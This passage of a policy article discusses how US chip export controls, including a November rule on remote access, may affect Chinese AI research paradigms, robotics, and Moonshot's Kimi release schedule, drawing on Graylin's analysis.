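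The second possibility reverses the usual argument for a different route, since researchers would find the new paradigm because they had more computing power, not because they had learned to do without it. This is reasonable, as a team with an unfamiliar idea has to run many failed experiments before one works. According to the same summary, China most lacks tolerance for uncertainty, meaning the willingness to devote resources to ideas that may fail instead of chasing places in the rankings. A chip shortage may make this worse, because a company with few chips will be reluctant to risk them on an untested theory.

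The shortage may still encourage alternatives over a longer period. Companies that sell large models are the least likely to abandon them, and a university group could work on an alternative for years before anyone noticed. But the chip controls will also affect robots, the alternative with the most momentum. Graylin says the software and training that let robots handle objects are the part most exposed to limits on compute.

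#### If remote access ends

Experts already disagreed in July about whether the controls were working. According to Graylin, supporters of the controls see China's weaker chips and the time lost adapting to them as the intended result. Opponents, in Graylin's account, argue that the controls were meant to prevent training abroad, larger clusters and better algorithms, and that these skills will remain after Washington changes its rules. Graylin judged that the controls had measurably hindered China's work at the frontier, but that tightening them further would achieve less than before.

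He wrote this before the November rule on remote access. The rule threatens training abroad, the most important of those workarounds, but does not affect efficient algorithms or domestic clusters. How much the laboratories lose will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how well it enforces the rule.

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected a complete loss to double the time between its major releases to a year or more. The company was preparing for slower progress on the same route. If American laboratories kept improving at the same speed, Moonshot's latest Kimi model would be about six months old on average instead of three, and a year old instead of six months just before each new release.
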